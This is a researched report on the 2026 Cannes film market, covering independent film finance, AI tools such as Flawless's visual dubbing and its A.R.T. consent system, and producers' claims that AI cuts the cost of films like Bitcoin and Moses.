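# AI vendors and dealmakers at the 2026 Cannes film market

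## The festival, the film market and the AI dispute before May 2026

The Marché du Film is the trade fair that runs alongside the Cannes Film Festival, on the French Riviera, each May. Producers go there to raise money, and distributors go to buy the right to release films. At the 2026 edition, a newer group of companies competed for their time by selling artificial intelligence tools for making, altering and translating films. One of them, Flawless, offered software that changes what actors appear to say on screen, and a system for recording whether those actors had agreed. Its co-founder, Scott Mann, is a film director. The vendors argued that such tools could save producers money without taking anything from performers, but many performers did not believe this.

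### A festival and a trade fair

"Cannes" can mean either the film festival or the film market, which take place in the same town at the same time. The festival's programmers choose a few dozen films for the official selection, and juries give prizes to some of them. In 2026 the top prize, the Palme d'Or, went to Cristian Mungiu's *Fjord*. The market dates from 1959, according to The Los Angeles Film School's *The Cannes Marché du Film Explained*. Companies there pay for passes, stands and screening rooms, and can show buyers almost anything they own without going through a selection process. A producer who advertises that a film screened "at Cannes" may mean either event.

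Guillaume Esmiol, the head of the Cannes film market, called it "three markets in one" in an interview with Roxborough (2026), published in *Cannes Market Goes Beyond Film Sales With AI, Creator Economy Focus*. People sell films there, raise money for films that have not been made yet, and attend about 250 panels and other events, among which Esmiol included the AI sessions.

The market ran from 12 to 20 May and the festival until 23 May. Marché du Film (2026) counted 16,000 registered market participants from more than 140 countries, including 1,700 buyers, and about 40,000 film professionals at the festival as a whole. These were record figures, but Stephen Follows (2026), in *Nine takeaways from the 2026 Cannes Marché du Film*, did not take them as a sign of health. He spent a week there and found shorter stays, fewer parties and more veterans skipping the official passes and meeting in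 hotels and cafés. He accepted the headcount but suspected that the market had mostly gained spectators.

### How an independent film gets sold

The market exists largely so that independent producers can raise money for their films. They have to get it from many sources, often before shooting starts, whereas a studio pays for its own films and releases them itself.

The western *The Brigands of Rattlecreek* came to Cannes in the usual way, as a package, meaning a project with its main talent already attached. Park Chan-wook was attached to direct, and Matthew McConaughey, Austin Butler and Pedro Pascal to act. Before the market opened, Screen Daily (2026) listed it among the projects that American sellers had announced. Such packages are hard to put together. Tamara Birkemoe, who runs the sales company Palisades Park Pictures, told the magazine that independents must lure stars away from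 better-paid studio, streaming and television work, and that everybody wants the same people.

A sales agent then offers the film to distributors, country by country. The agent for *Brigands* was 193, Patrick Wachsberger's company. According to a guide by the film-data firm Vitrina, agents send packages to their contacts two or three weeks before the market, so buyers have often evaluated a project before they arrive. 193 was among the American sellers who planned presentations for buyers in the first two days.

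A distributor who wants the film at that stage signs a pre-sale, promising a fixed sum, the minimum guarantee, for the right to release the film in one territory. The producer uses the signed contracts as collateral for a production loan. If a film costs $10 million and distributors in a dozen countries sign guarantees totaling $6 million, the producer can borrow against those guarantees but must find the other $4 million from public subsidies or from investors who take a share of the profits and may lose their entire investment.

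The North American rights to the star western *Brigands* were still unsold when Cannes ended. Screen Daily (2026) reported after the festival that Warner Bros Clockwork, a new distribution label, was in exclusive talks for them with the seller, 193. On 22 May, 193 had announced several territory sales in a press release that the magazine thought 193 had timed to help close other deals. The talks with Clockwork also covered Doug Liman's *Bitcoin*, a thriller whose makers used AI to generate its sets and lighting.

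Much of the selling at Cannes happens before anyone has seen a film, based on names and a budget. Distributors also compete for finished films that screen at the festival. Jordan Firstman's *Club Kid* screened in Un Certain Regard, a section of the official selection, and set off a bidding war. The American distributor A24 won worldwide rights for what Screen Daily believed was more than $17 million. Marie Kreutzer's *Gentle Monster*, in the main Competition, had found a distributor for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg before the festival began, and Netflix reportedly took the American rights. The Benelux buyer, Olivier Mortagne of Paradiso, said that only six Competition films were still available for his territory when the festival started.

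### Why money was short

Worldwide cinema admissions were about 5 billion in 2025, down from a pre-pandemic average of 7 billion in 2017–2019, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *FOCUS 2026* (2026), a statistical survey for people attending the market. European admissions fell by 5% in 2025, but European producers made a record 2,522 films, 297 more than the pre-pandemic average, according to the Observatory's *Asia drives global box office growth while European films hold strong locally* (2026). Esmiol told Roxborough that, as a result, some distributors found it harder to buy films, or to pay what they used to.

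Television and streaming income had shrunk too. Smaller American distributors used to count on selling a film to a streaming service soon after its cinema run. Screen Daily reported that streamers were buying fewer of these films and favouring their own productions, which left the distributors struggling to offer meaningful guarantees. Elsa Ramo, a Los Angeles lawyer who works on independent film deals, called it "the softest, most unreliable US market it's been for a while". She expected producers to spend Cannes courting equity investors to make up for uncertain pre-sales, and Follows found that private investors were stepping in as pre-sales weakened.

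There were no big Hollywood premieres either. According to Follows, 2026 was the first year since 2017 in which no major studio brought an expensive would-be blockbuster. Semafor noted that studios lose control of a film's marketing when they premiere it at a festival. The 2023 Indiana Jones film did poorly at the box office after critics at Cannes reviewed it harshly. Film Comment's *Cannes 2026* (2026) pointed to the expense for other American companies, as the Iran war was raising air fares. The studios' absence probably reduced attention to Cannes more than it reduced dealmaking there, since a studio with its own distribution arm has little need of pre-sales.

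European buyers mostly told Screen Daily that they had had a good market. Several British sellers agreed, and one said she had received offers on the spot, which had not been happening before. The general view was that the packages were better than in 2025, but buyers complained about prices. In many territories, Lionsgate was reportedly asking up to five times as much for the sequel to *The Housemaid*, a hit with Sydney Sweeney, as it had for the original. The magazine added that, as buyers struggled to meet such demands, talk turned to whether AI would bring production budgets down.

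Pre-sales help explain why producers are interested in AI. If AI could cut $3 million from the cost of the $10 million film in the example above, the same $6 million of guarantees would leave a gap of $1 million instead of $4 million. A film that could not go ahead would then be close to fully financed, without any distributor paying more. This gives producers a strong reason to listen to vendors, but it isn't evidence that the saving is real.

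### Assistive AI, generative AI, likeness and digital replica

The people selling AI at Cannes tried hard to distinguish assistive AI from generative AI. The industry uses "assistive AI" for tools that help people plan their work, or that alter or support work they have already made. Generative AI models produce new images, video, sound or text from prompts or reference material.

Flawless' *What Is Assistive AI?* (2026), which the company published the day after the market closed, draws the sharpest contrast between assistive and generative AI. Its example of assistive AI is the comedy *Playdate*, whose makers used visual dubbing to replace five lines containing profanity. Software changed the actors' mouths to match new words, so nobody had to go back to the set. The nearest example of generative AI in the official selection was Steven Soderbergh's documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview*.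 Follows reported that about a tenth of its running time consists of video of Lennon and Yoko Ono that Soderbergh generated with technology from Meta.

Flawless counts a use of AI as assistive if a human would still have done the job without the tool and the AI improved the result. The test classifies uses by their effect on the worker and ignores what the software computes, and Flawless sells tools that fall on the assistive side. The company also wrote that generative AI "removes the human from the equation entirely", which is hard to reconcile with a film that Soderbergh directed.

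A likeness is a person's recognisable face, body or voice. The makers of *The Brutalist* (2024) used AI on Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones's Hungarian dialogue, which caused an argument in the industry when it came out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood* (2025).

A digital replica is a computer-made version of a real performer's likeness. Typically, a production team scans an actor on set so that a digital double can appear in the film. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin from the American actors' union, also covers replicas not made for a particular film, such as one an actor owns and licenses to producers. When a production scans an actor for a film, the employer legally owns the replica but needs the actor's consent, and usually must pay again, before using it in another project.

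SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) defines a "synthetic performer" as a wholly synthetic character with no real person behind it. A character that resembles an actual performer is a replica, and the replica rules apply. A character voiced by a live actor is not a synthetic performer either. These distinctions matter because they determine whether there is a real actor who can withhold consent, as there is with a replica.

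### Tilly Norwood, Sora and InterPositive

Until the autumn of 2025, synthetic performers existed mostly as a provision in contracts. Then Eline Van der Velden, a Dutch producer and comedian, promoted one named Tilly Norwood at an industry conference attached to the Zurich Film Festival. Norwood was a young "actress" from Xicoia, which bills itself as an AI talent studio. Van der Velden said that talent agencies were interested and that she expected to announce a signing soon.

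Actors were furious and directed much of their anger at the agents. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Melissa Barrera hoped every actor would leave any agent who signed Norwood, and that Natasha Lyonne called for all the guilds to boycott the agency. Lyonne was then directing a feature billed as using "ethical" AI, so she was not objecting to the technology as such. SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood was not an actor but a character generated by a program trained on the work of countless performers without permission or pay. Van der Velden answered that Norwood was "a piece of art" and not a replacement for a human being.

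Norwood became a bargaining problem for the actors' union. Observers expected the union to demand a "Tilly Tax", under which a producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a human would have earned in the role, eliminating any saving. Two studio sources told TheWrap, in *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, that the studios would not accept this because such casting was still hypothetical for them. The tentative agreement, whose details the union released as Cannes opened, instead bars studios from putting a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play unless it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define. Producers must notify the union and bargain, and if they reach no agreement, the union can seek damages that may exceed an actor's pay. Producers must also show that a digital replica of a real actor would not do. Duncan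 Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that replicas and synthetic performers differ very little in what they can do; the difference is that a union member gets paid for the replica and can refuse it.

No outside studio had yet tested the question by casting Norwood. Norwood later got a lead role in *Misaligned*, a feature that went into development in July 2026, but the company behind it was Van der Velden's own Particle6, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*.

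Sora, by contrast, frightened people because anyone could use it. OpenAI released the app in September 2025 for making and sharing short AI videos, and it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Users were soon making realistic clips of Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. doing outlandish things. OpenAI cracked down only after family estates and an actors' union protested, AP (2026) reported. Disney nevertheless agreed to license more than 200 characters for the service and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

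On 24 March 2026, seven weeks before Cannes, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The Disney deal ended too, and no money had changed hands, a source told Axios. The reporting gives reasons other than the protests. Downloads had dropped by 45% by January, and OpenAI was trying to simplify its range of products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The Ankler still listed "OpenAI's animated project *Critterz*" among the most talked-about titles for sale at the 2026 market.

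Meanwhile, Netflix announced on 5 March that it had bought InterPositive, a company that the actor and director Ben Affleck had founded four years earlier. Its software adjusts colours, adds effects and reframes shots after filming, and is not meant for making a film from scratch, as Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) explained. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck wrote that his team had filmed its own training material on a soundstage and built models around film-making techniques "rather than performances". This pre-empted a repeat of the charge the union had made against Norwood. Each production can adapt the model with its own raw footage, according to TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman’s $70 Million AI-Made Movie*.

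Netflix did not disclose the terms, but TheWrap reported a price of $600 million, which would be about $50 million per employee for a company of about a dozen people. Anyone selling AI tools to film-makers that spring could cite the reported price and the fact that an Oscar winner had been on the selling side.

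## What Flawless offered and how its tools work

Scott Mann, like Ben Affleck, was a film-maker selling AI software. TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026) reports that he promoted it on a Cannes beach while wearing a pin that read "Fuck AI". An image description in the article misnames him Todd Mann.

### Mann's argument

The pin got him attention and fitted his argument. Mann thinks actors are right to be angry at companies that use people's faces and work without permission. In an AP report carried by Newsday (2026), he called unlicensed generative AI bad without qualification, and complained that people use "AI" as a catchall for very different things. He wanted the industry "to come together on the right stuff and to fight the wrong stuff". He told TheWrap that film-makers who put their heads in the sand would "get wiped out".

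He also told AP that "our industry needs saving" and that AI offered the technological change it needed. Producers who came to Cannes short of pre-sales could probably agree at least that the industry needed saving.

His most persuasive argument came from his own work as a director. In 2014 Lionsgate hired him to make the crime thriller *Heist* with Robert De Niro. He recalled in TNW's *Inside the AI startup refining Hollywood* (2025) that he was "horrified" when he saw a foreign-language version. Translators usually rewrite dialogue to fit the mouth movements on film, and where the words still don't fit, voice actors adjust their delivery to hide the mismatch. So conventional dubbing already changes a performance, often badly. If software can change the mouth movements instead, the translator can stay closer to the script.

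Editors face a similar problem when a film needs a new line after shooting ends. They can bring the actor back for a reshoot or cut to something else while the line plays, according to *What is a Vub?*, a page in Flawless' online manual. Cutting away avoids altering the actor's face but takes the actor off screen.

Mann also said he had gone to the actors' union early. Flawless had altered dialogue in his thriller *Fall*, which Lionsgate released in August 2022. By his account, the studio was ready to pull the film unless the union cleared it. Flawless presented a plan that included legitimately sourced data and extra consent for significant changes, and the union gave it "the thumbs up". ChatGPT came out three months after the film's release, so Flawless didn't invent its consent policy in response to the public backlash against generative AI.

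### The platform announced on 15 May

On the fourth day of the market, Flawless (2026) announced what it called "the industry's first rights-first AI platform for filmmaking". The company already sold DeepEditor, which changes dialogue and performances during editing, and TrueSync, a service for translating whole films. The new platform is meant to combine these with other companies' AI tools. The Artistic Rights Treasury, or A.R.T., would manage performers' rights across all the tools and record what performers had agreed to.

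Flawless named three "early technology participants": Google DeepMind, the voice company Respeecher and the dubbing company Dubformer. Buzz Hays, who leads Google's work with the entertainment industry, praised the "thoughtful framework" in the announcement. Flawless did not say which DeepMind models film-makers would get or what they could do with them. The company has promised in *Ethical Data and Artistic Rights* that DeepEditor uses no third-party models in "final pixel", the images that end up in the film. It has not said whether that promise will cover tools that outside companies bring to the platform.

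The announcement credited "Hollywood guilds and studios" with helping to design the platform but didn't name any, and TheWrap noted in its festival coverage that they "remain unnamed". In August 2026, Flawless' product page, *DeepEditor*, did name customers, listing Disney, Warner Bros., Netflix, Sony Pictures and other studios and streamers under the heading "Trusted by". But a studio can be a customer, buying a few altered shots for example, without having helped design the platform.

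The company's best asset was a long endorsement from SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who negotiates actors' AI terms. Few vendors could get a similar one from him. He wrote that he had been sceptical at first and that his team had met well over a hundred AI companies, but that Flawless had "consistently lived up to" its principles. He vouched for the company's conduct, but he did not write that the union had helped to build the platform or had certified it, or that a production using A.R.T. would automatically meet the union's contract.

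Flawless made A.R.T. public in August 2023, a month after SAG-AFTRA went on strike partly over AI. In *The Age of AI and Artists*, Flawless described it as an internal "rights management solution for generative AI" and offered to open it to other companies' products. DeepEditor went on sale in February 2025 with A.R.T. built in, TNW (2025) reported. The news at Cannes was that Flawless could name some companies that had accepted its 2023 offer.

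### How the software changes a mouth

While looking for a better way to dub *Heist*, Mann found Deep Video Portraits, a 2018 paper describing a method for reanimating a face in existing video. He contacted the researchers, and together they made De Niro's character speak German. Mann then founded Flawless with Nick Lynes, a technology entrepreneur. Hyeongwoo Kim, the paper's lead author, later became an inventor on a Flawless patent.

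That patent, *Modification of objects in film* (Mann, Garrido and colleagues, 2022), is the fullest public account of the method. Flawless hasn't published the design of the models that DeepEditor now runs, so the current product may differ from the patent in some details.

If an actor said "train" on set and the story now needs "plane", the footage won't match the new word because the actor's lips don't close, as they must for a *p*.

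The software first tracks the actor's face through the shot, crops it out of each frame and lines up the crops. It may throw out frames in which the head has turned too far, because it is hard to train a network on a face from every angle at once.

Next, the software fits a 3D model of the actor's face to each frame. One set of numbers describes the face's basic shape, which stays the same, and another describes how the face deforms from frame to frame as the actor talks. Because the two sets are separate, the software can change how the mouth moves without changing the face's basic shape.

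The digital face looks like crude computer graphics, so Mann and colleagues train a neural network on footage of the same actor to make it look photographic. For each frame, the software draws the crude mouth over the real one, and the network has to reconstruct the real frame from this composite. The software measures the errors against the real frame and corrects the network. The training is also "adversarial", which usually means that a second network is trained to distinguish the reconstructions from genuine footage, and the first improves until they are hard to tell apart. The rest of the face stays visible in the composite, so the network can also use it to match the new mouth's lighting and colour.

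Productions have plenty of material for this, since a shoot typically generates hundreds of hours of footage, most of which never reaches the screen. DeepEditor's users can upload alternate takes as training data. Flawless' *Training Data and Model Training* recommends at least 15 seconds showing a variety of mouth shapes, with the inside of the mouth visible and similar lighting and camera angle. The limit is 5,000 frames, or about three and a half minutes of film at 24 frames a second. An editor can reuse the resulting model to try another line in the same shot, but a different shot needs a new model, according to Flawless' *Create Your Vub*.

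In the patent, the mouth movements for "plane" come from a video of somebody speaking the new words. The software fits the digital face to that person too, and uses their movements to update the actor's. DeepEditor can also work from a sound recording alone, changing the lips and keeping the emotional expression of the original take. With video, it also copies the speaker's expression.

Flawless writes in its manual that this new material is "always derived from the actor themselves", but that can't be true of everything the company sells. For translated films, Flawless tells customers in *Perfect Sync For Every Dub* that they can use the original actors or voice actors, and Mann and colleagues expected the driving face in visual dubbing to be a dubbing actor's. A Swedish actor's mouth may therefore follow a dubbing actor's timing and delivery.

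If software copies a dubbing actor's mouth directly, the person on screen starts to move like the dubbing actor. *Neural Style-Preserving Visual Dubbing* (2019), a paper that Mann and colleagues cite, describes a method that avoids this by converting the dubbing actor's movements into the original actor's style. The researchers tested it by dubbing two expressive German speakers into English, using neutral performances as the source. The lips followed the English, and the speakers kept their mannerisms, including one man's habit of nearly closing his eyes.

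Finally, the network renders a photographic version of the new mouth, and the software blends it into the shot. DeepEditor alters only the area from below the eyes to the upper neck. To match the colours, the patented method blurs both the original face and the new one, then compares them at every pixel:

corrected colour = new colour × (blurred original ÷ blurred new)

If the original cheek is a fifth darker than the new one, the ratio is 0.8 and the software darkens the new cheek by a fifth. The blur lets the software copy the light falling on the face without copying the old lips.

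To avoid a visible jump at the start or end of an altered passage, the software also gradually warps the old mouth towards the shape of the new one while dissolving between them. It can time the alteration to be strongest on sounds such as *p*, *b* and *m*, when viewers are most likely to notice lips that fail to close.

A five-second shot takes about 60 to 90 minutes to process, and extra training footage can extend that to more than a day. For good results, Flawless' *Vubbing FAQs* recommends shots where both eyes stay in view, nothing passes in front of the lower face, and the actor doesn't have a full beard. Many shots in an ordinary film fail at least one of these conditions, for example because a character turns away or drinks from a glass while talking.

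Flawless advertises the output as "indistinguishable from original photography", but its manual warns that no AI tool is "absolutely pixel-perfect in every scenario". A visual effects artist can clean up the remaining faults by hand. In 2025 the company's help pages warned about blurry teeth and attributed them to DeepEditor's use of "generative AI". Flawless now avoids that term for its own product.

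Other developers have had similar trouble. *UniSync* (2026), a paper proposing a fix, reports that older lip-sync systems often blurred the picture, and that newer ones that repaint only a masked area around the mouth can leave patches of the wrong colour. *TBDub* (2026), by Li, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, compares their system with a strong earlier one. Their full model raised viewers' average ratings by 0.14 points for lip-sync, 0.95 for keeping the person's identity and 0.90 for visual quality. By September 2026, it seems, making the mouth look as though it belonged to the person had become harder than making the lips match the sound.

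### One line on its way through A.R.T.

An editor who wants to change "train" to "plane" first chooses a project type. "Editing" turns on A.R.T., the consent system. "Localization" skips it and is for productions that already have a dubbing agreement or comprehensive consent from the actors. Flawless does not check for either. It trusts customers "to act in good faith", according to Flawless' *The Artistic Rights Treasury (A.R.T.)*.

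The editor also names a rights clearance manager, who is responsible for collecting consent. The manager is usually someone in post-production, and Flawless' *A.R.T. for Requesters* allows editors to nominate themselves.

At this stage the editor can use a temporary recording of the line, and DeepEditor produces a watermarked draft. When the editor asks to download a clean copy, the manager gets an email. According to Flawless' *A.R.T. for Rights Clearance Managers*, the manager can then refuse the request, record that the production already has the actor's consent, ask the actor, or rule that the shot needs no consent. As an example of the last choice, Flawless describes a draft for a screening that isn't the version the production would like to show the actor.

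If the manager decides to ask, they enter an email address for the actor or the actor's agent. The recipient logs in with a one-time code, watches the altered shot and clicks "Approve" or "Decline". In early 2025 TNW reported that actors who disliked a change could submit their own takes, but Flawless' *A.R.T. for Rights Holders* describes only one response besides yes or no, an optional note.

Once the actor approves, the editor can download the shot without a watermark and put it in the cut. If the actor later records a better version of the line, DeepEditor has to regenerate the mouth from the new recording. For the finished film, the production pays for a final-quality version made from the original camera footage. A.R.T. requires consent for final versions as well as drafts unless the manager has turned this off. The shot then goes to the visual effects and colour teams like any other.

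If the actor declines, the production can still override the decision and download the shot immediately. A.R.T. records the override in a ledger. The actor's protection then comes from the contract and the union rules, and the ledger entry might help to enforce them.

Flawless has not published how many requests actors have received, how many they declined or how often productions overrode them. Its guides do not explain whether an actor hears about an override. Mann's speaker biography for MIT Technology Review credits A.R.T. with "guaranteeing proper consent and compensation for all parties". The guides mention that consent records can help with compensation, but do not describe a step for paying anyone.

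### The films so far

Flawless claims "hundreds" of productions and "thousands" of shots. That works out to anywhere from a couple of shots to a few dozen per production, so the typical job is probably a repair to a few scenes. Mann told TheWrap that many people who use AI tools are reluctant to admit it. He may well be right, but that reluctance also means outsiders can examine only a handful of the company's films.

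The best-known film edited with Flawless's tools is *Fall*. Lionsgate wanted a PG-13 rating, which lets children under 13 in with a caution to parents, but the film had 36 uses of "fuck" and was heading for an R, which requires under-17s to bring an adult. The cast recorded milder words and Flawless changed their mouths to match. TNW first reported 36 replacements, but Mann kept one "fuck", so the total should be 35. The film got its PG-13 and reportedly grossed $21 million on a $3 million budget, though nobody knows what it would have earned with an R.

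Replacing five lines in *Playdate* also took that film from R to PG-13. Its producer, Jason Benoit, credited the work with opening the film to families, and Flawless advertises that the film reached number one on Prime Video. Flawless' *DeepEditor Token Types & Pricing* lists a final version at $875 per face per shot for worldwide streaming and $3,500 for worldwide cinema release. If each of *Playdate*'s five lines took one shot, the job would cost $4,375 at list price, excluding the recording sessions and the editor's time. For *Fall*, 35 shots at the cinema rate would cost $122,500, or about 4% of the budget.

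Flawless translated an entire film into English, the Swedish science-fiction adventure *UFO Sweden*, which cost 39 million kronor (about €3.4 million) to make. The original actors recorded their lines again in English, and XYZ Films released the result in American cinemas on 9 May 2025 as *Watch the Skies*. Flawless calls it the world's first theatrical release of a visually translated feature.

Flawless may have been first with a theatrical release, but others had already shown that the technique could work for a whole film. Three years earlier, in *The Champion*, Seymour, Li and colleagues (2022) presented a Polish war film whose actors had performed in German and then again in English, with software rebuilding their faces for the English version. Hao Li's company Pinscreen did the work with Adapt Entertainment. In *Don't get lost in Translation*, Li called it the first complete feature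 to have its lips synchronised this way.

On Rotten Tomatoes, 83% of 23 critics liked *Watch the Skies*, although that score covers the story and acting as well as the dubbing. The Numbers' *UFO Sweden (2023)* lists no American gross, and its $35,602 from other countries comes from releases before the English version existed. The English version may have earned money that isn't recorded there. Flawless told the Cannes market that the film's "success" had shown a way to reach a global audience, but a distributor deciding whether to pay for the same treatment has no public box-office figure to support that claim.

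In May 2026, Flawless announced three more visually translated films, *Tatami*, *The Light* and *Smugglers*, which it planned to release within "the coming year".

### Amazon's lip-sync and the complaints at Netflix

Streaming services have more reason than most distributors to want this technology, because they show the same programmes in many countries. In September 2026 Amazon added AI lip-sync to the English version of *Maxton Hall*, a German romance and Prime Video's most-watched international original series. TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026) reported that the feature covered the first two seasons and that the third would follow in early December.

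For Amazon's English dub, people translated and recorded the dialogue as usual, and then a mixture of AI and conventional visual effects adjusted the German actors' lips. A year earlier, Amazon had begun testing AI-assisted dubbing on 12 films and series without altering the picture.

This was a better commercial test than *Watch the Skies* because the series already had a large audience and viewers didn't have to buy a ticket to try the new version. Amazon did not name the AI system or explain how much of the work it automated. Flawless lists Prime Video among its customers, but that doesn't show it worked on *Maxton Hall*. Amazon promised "creative oversight" to protect the creators' vision, which differs from asking each actor to approve the changes to their mouth, as Flawless says A.R.T. is meant to do.

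In November, viewers began complaining about the mouths in Netflix's romantic comedy *The Christmas Switch*. Rawden (2026), in *The Internet Can’t Stop Talking About People’s Mouths*, placed the film in the "uncanny valley", where something looks almost human, and wrote that after two minutes of watching "You can't unsee it". It is not established that Netflix used AI lip-sync on the film. Ordinary dubbing can also look wrong, because the actor's lips are still forming words in another language.

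## The producers' case that AI makes films cheaper

Using AI to change a few lines of dialogue can spare a producer a reshoot, but it does little to reduce the cost of a whole film. Some producers at Cannes argued that AI could do much more by supplying the most expensive things in a script, such as distant locations, huge sets and monsters, letting people make films they otherwise couldn't afford.

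Alex Mashrabov, who runs the AI video company Higgsfield, told Screen Daily that an independent film's distribution defines its budget, and the budget defines what is creatively possible. A producer who can raise $6 million has to choose a $6 million script, however good the $50 million one is. If AI made the $50 million script cheap enough to film, the producer could choose either.

Kent Sanderson, chief executive of the American distributor Bleecker Street, told a Cannes panel that AI would lower production costs. According to Newsday (2026), he also thought that within a couple of years people working in their basements could probably make films that pass for Marvel productions. That would help people who want to make such films, but it would also make the films harder to sell at a high price, because distributors have little reason to pay a lot for something anyone can make.

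The French director Xavier Gens, who made *Under Paris*, a 2024 Netflix film about a shark in the Seine, gave a more modest estimate. According to Netflix Junkie's *Netflix Director behind 'Under Paris' Showcases Growing Acceptance for AI in Films*, he told Reuters at Cannes that with AI he would have needed three months instead of a year, and €2 million for visual effects instead of €4 million. Gens knows what the conventional effects cost because he commissioned them, but he was guessing about the AI version. Most of the producers promoting AI at Cannes had instead made a film with AI and were guessing what it would have cost without it.

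### A biblical epic in one week

Jon Erwin, a former 3D animator, had used AI on *House of David*, Amazon's series about the biblical king. By Cannes he had finished a companion series, *The Old Stories: Moses*, starring Ben Kingsley. As he left an AI company's yacht party, he told TheWrap that the technology was "the only way to bring jobs back to LA". He said *Moses* took half the usual time and budget. The first episode took three months instead of six.

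Erwin filmed all three episodes in one week in Culver City, on a studio lot that Amazon now owns. Cecil B. DeMille hired hundreds of workers to build Jerusalem there in 1926 for *The King of Kings*, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. Erwin's team generated much of the architecture, the desert and the supernatural events with AI. A conventional version would have needed months of shooting in several places. Erwin's argument about jobs is that a production that generates its desert, instead of travelling to a real one, can stay in Los Angeles and hire local people for whatever work remains.

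Erwin has not published the budget of *Moses* or of the conventional series he had in mind, so it isn't clear what cost he was halving. *Moses* lasts about an hour in total, in episodes of about 20 minutes, and WORD FM pointed out that shorter episodes are cheaper anyway. If Erwin was comparing it with a series of longer episodes, some of the saving comes from the shorter running time rather than from AI.

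A half-price series may not be a bargain for Amazon if viewers like it less. *The Old Stories*, Religion Unplugged's review of the series, found the theological case for it sounder than the execution, and its headline described the epic as having "an artificial soul".

Erwin's side also has a commercial interest in AI filmmaking. Wonder Project, the studio that made the series with Amazon, has set up a joint venture with the AI video company Luma to produce films this way, according to TokenFeed's *Luma builds an AI studio. Its first film is about Moses*. Still, unlike most people promoting AI at Cannes, Erwin had used the tools on a series that a major streamer commissioned and released.

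### How Doug Liman shot *Bitcoin*

The producers of *Bitcoin*, also known as *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, claimed a much larger saving. They put the budget at $70 million and said the film would have cost more than $300 million without AI. The script has about 200 locations, including Antarctica, Antigua and Las Vegas. Casey Affleck plays Craig Wright, a computer scientist who may or may not have invented the currency, and Gal Gadot plays a journalist who investigates him.

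TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie Starring Casey Affleck* describes how the production took over a former car showroom in West London and built a stage that the producers call the "gray box". Effects crews usually film actors against blue or green so that software can replace the background. Liman's team tried both colours, disliked the results and covered the room in grey.

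Production designer Oliver Scholl had started work the previous October with drawings, renderings and 3D models, much as he would on any film. His team fed these into the AI, which generated versions of the sets before shooting began. Scholl said this differed from typing a request into ChatGPT and accepting the result, because his prompts already contained a picture of what he wanted. Cinematographer Henry Braham then lit each scene inside the software.

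On the stage, large overhead lamps lit everything brightly and evenly. The actors wore their real costumes, handled real props and walked on rough stairs and platforms that a construction crew had built. Liman finished shooting in 20 days. Ryan Kavanaugh, one of the producers, said the AI builds everything else around each filmed performance, but he would not name the program.

TheWrap reported that the producers describe *Bitcoin* as the first "fully-generated, studio-quality AI feature film", although it has 107 human cast members. Kavanaugh said that "the performances are the performances" and that AI would not alter them. Other reports partly conflict with this. *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* (No Film School) reported that the production would use AI to adjust actors' lips, faces and bodies to avoid reshoots. *Doug Liman's 'Bitcoin' Will Have AI-Enhanced Versions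 of Zuckerberg, Putin* (Ruimy, 2026), citing Deadline, reported that AI would also make some actors' faces look more like the public figures they play.

The method clearly saves some money. The production covered 200 locations in 20 days, which a travelling crew could never manage. It didn't have to fly anyone to Antarctica, and it needed its cast for only three weeks. But much of the work moved to post-production, for which Liman planned 30 weeks with 55 AI artists. He was still in the middle of it when the film went on sale at Cannes.

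### The $300 million version

Kavanaugh said that he and his colleagues had budgeted a conventional production of *Bitcoin* at more than $300 million and concluded that the film was "obviously unproducible" that way. If so, AI did not save them $230 million, because they would never have raised or spent that money.

The figure is also doubtful. Ruimy gives the conventional cost as $200–300 million, so the claimed saving could be from $130 million to $230 million. A No Film School writer could not see how a thriller about a journalist would reach $300 million, a sum associated with superhero films and *Avatar* sequels, but admitted to not having read the script.

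A producer without AI would probably have cut most of the 200 locations, built a few sets and used ordinary visual effects for the rest. Before generative AI, film crews could already avoid travel by shooting against a green screen or a wall of LED panels that displays a digital landscape, as on *The Mandalorian*. A fair comparison would price Liman's film shot this way with the same stars. The difference between that budget and $70 million would be what AI saved. The saving could still be large, since digital artists would otherwise have to build each background by hand, but the producers have not published such a budget or said how much of the $70 million went on the cast and how much on AI.

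The producers' argument is stronger if *Bitcoin* is compared with no film at all, since AI may have made an otherwise impossible script possible to film. But the film is still expensive. CinemaChords' *Warner Bros' Clockwork Wins Cannes Bidding War* puts the budget of *The Brigands of Rattlecreek*, the star western from the same sales company, at about $60 million, and *Bitcoin* costs more than that. Liman seems to have used AI to get a bigger film for his money, which benefits a director but doesn't help a producer who can raise only $6 million.

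The $300 million figure is useful to the producers even if it is unrealistic. While developing the film, Kavanaugh and his partners founded a company, Acme AI & FX, to make other films the same way. Acme has ten more projects planned. It has studios in London and Los Angeles, is building another in New York, and intends to open in Vancouver and Spain. No Film School asked whether *Bitcoin* was "a $70 million tech demo" to sell Acme's services to studio executives. It is at least partly that, but it is also a film with Affleck and Gadot that distributors can sell.

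### Who bought *Bitcoin*

The sales company 193 offered *Bitcoin* to distributors at the Majestic hotel, where TheWrap saw a steady stream of curious buyers. The company announced on 22 May that Sun Distribution had bought the rights for Latin America, Spain and South Africa, Screen Daily reported. Sun was the only buyer named for *Bitcoin*. It also bought two other films from 193 at the market, *Brigands* and Fernando Meirelles's satire *Art*, so the deal may reflect a good relationship with the seller as much as enthusiasm for AI.

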